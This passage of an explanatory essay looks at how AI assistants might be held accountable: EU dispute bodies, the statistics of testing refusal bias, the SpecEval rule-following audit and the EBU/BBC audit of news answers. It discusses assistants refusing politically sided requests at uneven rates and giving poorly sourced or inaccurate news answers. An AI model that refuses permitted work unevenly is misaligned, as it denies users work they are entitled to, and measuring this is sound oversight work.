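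The European Union gives companies less say over who judges them. Under Article 21 of its Digital Services Act, national regulators certify bodies to settle disputes about content moderation. Each body must be independent of the platforms and have suitable expertise, and certification lasts up to five years. The complainant chooses which certified body hears the case and pays little or nothing. The procedure is open to people who reported someone else's post as well as those whose own posts were removed. The Oversight Board, by contrast, takes appeals only from account holders, though anyone may comment on a case it has chosen.

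According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. One of them, the Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, had received nearly 10,000 disputes by that autumn, but only about a third fell within its remit. It ruled against the platforms in more than three-quarters of over 1,500 decisions. Many of those rulings were defaults, which it issues when a platform fails to supply the disputed content, so the figures do not show that platforms are wrong three-quarters of the time. A similar default rule would suit AI assistants, because a company that could not produce its records would lose the case.

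The rulings do not bind the platforms, which need only take part in good faith and publish the share of decisions they carry out. The funding creates a risk of bias toward complainants, the opposite of the risk at the Oversight Board. Platforms pay most of the fees and complainants choose the body, so a body that often finds for complainants may attract more business. Regulators can withdraw a body's certificate, but they would first have to notice a pattern in its rulings.

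Neither system covers ordinary conversations with an assistant. The European procedure applies to online platforms that spread users' content to the public, and an assistant's private answer generally falls outside it. The disputes both systems handle are also easier to judge one at a time, because a moderator either removed a post or did not, and the post is still there to examine.

### Why one complaint proves little

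Suppose an assistant refuses 10 percent of requests for essays supporting stricter gun laws and 10 percent of requests for essays opposing them, so it has no bias between the two. If a user tests it by asking for one of each, the chance that it refuses exactly one is 2 × 0.10 × 0.90, or 18 percent. If a million people tried this, about 90,000 could truthfully complain that it refused only the essay supporting stricter laws, and another 90,000 that it refused only the essay opposing them.

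To show bias, an adjudicator has to compare refusal rates over many answers. Statisticians usually want a test that gives a false alarm no more than 5 percent of the time and detects a real difference at least 80 percent of the time, which they call 80 percent *power*. If the true refusal rates on the two sides are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of answers needed on each side is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

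The figure 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, two values that come from the two standards. The part in square brackets measures how much chance variation to expect, and the last part is the square of the difference the test is designed to detect.

If the assistant refuses 10 percent of requests on one side and 15 percent on the other, the bracketed terms add up to 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175. Dividing by 0.05² gives 87, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 680 answers a side. If the rates are 10 and 11 percent, the bracketed terms fall slightly to 0.1879, but the squared difference is 25 times smaller, so the test needs nearly 15,000 answers a side.

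If people made 10 million such requests on each side, even a gap of one percentage point would mean that the assistant refused 100,000 more on one side than on the other.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Sending one request 680 times would reveal little about the issue as a whole, so the tester needs many different requests. A tester who examines 20 issues should expect about one false alarm even if the assistant is even-handed, and should therefore repeat any test that seems to show bias.

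These numbers help in judging the tests that companies publish. OpenAI's test suite is designed to cover as much of the Spec as possible with few examples. It can show that a model largely ignores a rule, but it would probably miss a modest difference between two political sides. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against published rules, using language models as judges. With each company's own model as judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84 percent on following the company's constitution, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79 percent on following the Spec. GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation. The companies have since replaced those models and rewritten the rules, and a judge model may share the faults of the model it judges.

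Large tests are more affordable than they first appear. Software can generate 30,000 answers cheaply and sort most refusals from the rest. Having people read the answers is the expensive part. At two minutes per answer, it would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. A regulator could afford that for a few important issues but not for every complaint, so it would make more sense to use complaints to decide what to test.

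### The broadcasters' audit of news answers

The most ambitious outside audit so far is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published in October 2025. Both organizations have editorial standards of their own. Journalists from 22 public service broadcasters in 18 countries questioned free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity about the news in 14 languages. They graded about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact.

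Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Poor sourcing was the most common, with 31 percent of answers having serious faults such as missing or misleading attributions. Serious inaccuracies were also common, appearing in 20 percent. Some answers still named Francis as pope after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of poor sourcing.

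Companies could not dismiss the audit's results as a few unrepresentative screenshots, as they might a single complaint, because broadcasters asked a common set of questions during a fixed period and judged all the answers by the same criteria. The broadcasters did not need access to anyone's private conversations. Because journalists in each country judged answers in their own language, the results did not depend on an English-speaking public or on a judge chosen by the companies.

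The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome, however, because they compete with assistants for people who want news, and they want technology companies to give them more credit and control over their material. The graders generally knew which assistant they were judging. They did not grade a comparable set of human-written news summaries, so the 45 percent figure has no benchmark. The study also tested products from May and June 2025, which have changed a good deal since. In the BBC's own part of the study, 37 percent of answers had significant problems, down from 51 percent in a similar test it had run about six months earlier.

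Accuracy and sourcing are also easier to grade than influence on norms. Two journalists can check who the pope is, but they might disagree about whether an answer on caring for ageing parents makes choosing a care home seem too normal. An audit of such answers would need graders with different views on the subject, and the auditors should publish the graders' disagreements along with the average grade. They would also need to examine many answers together, because the slant might lie in what an assistant usually leaves out.
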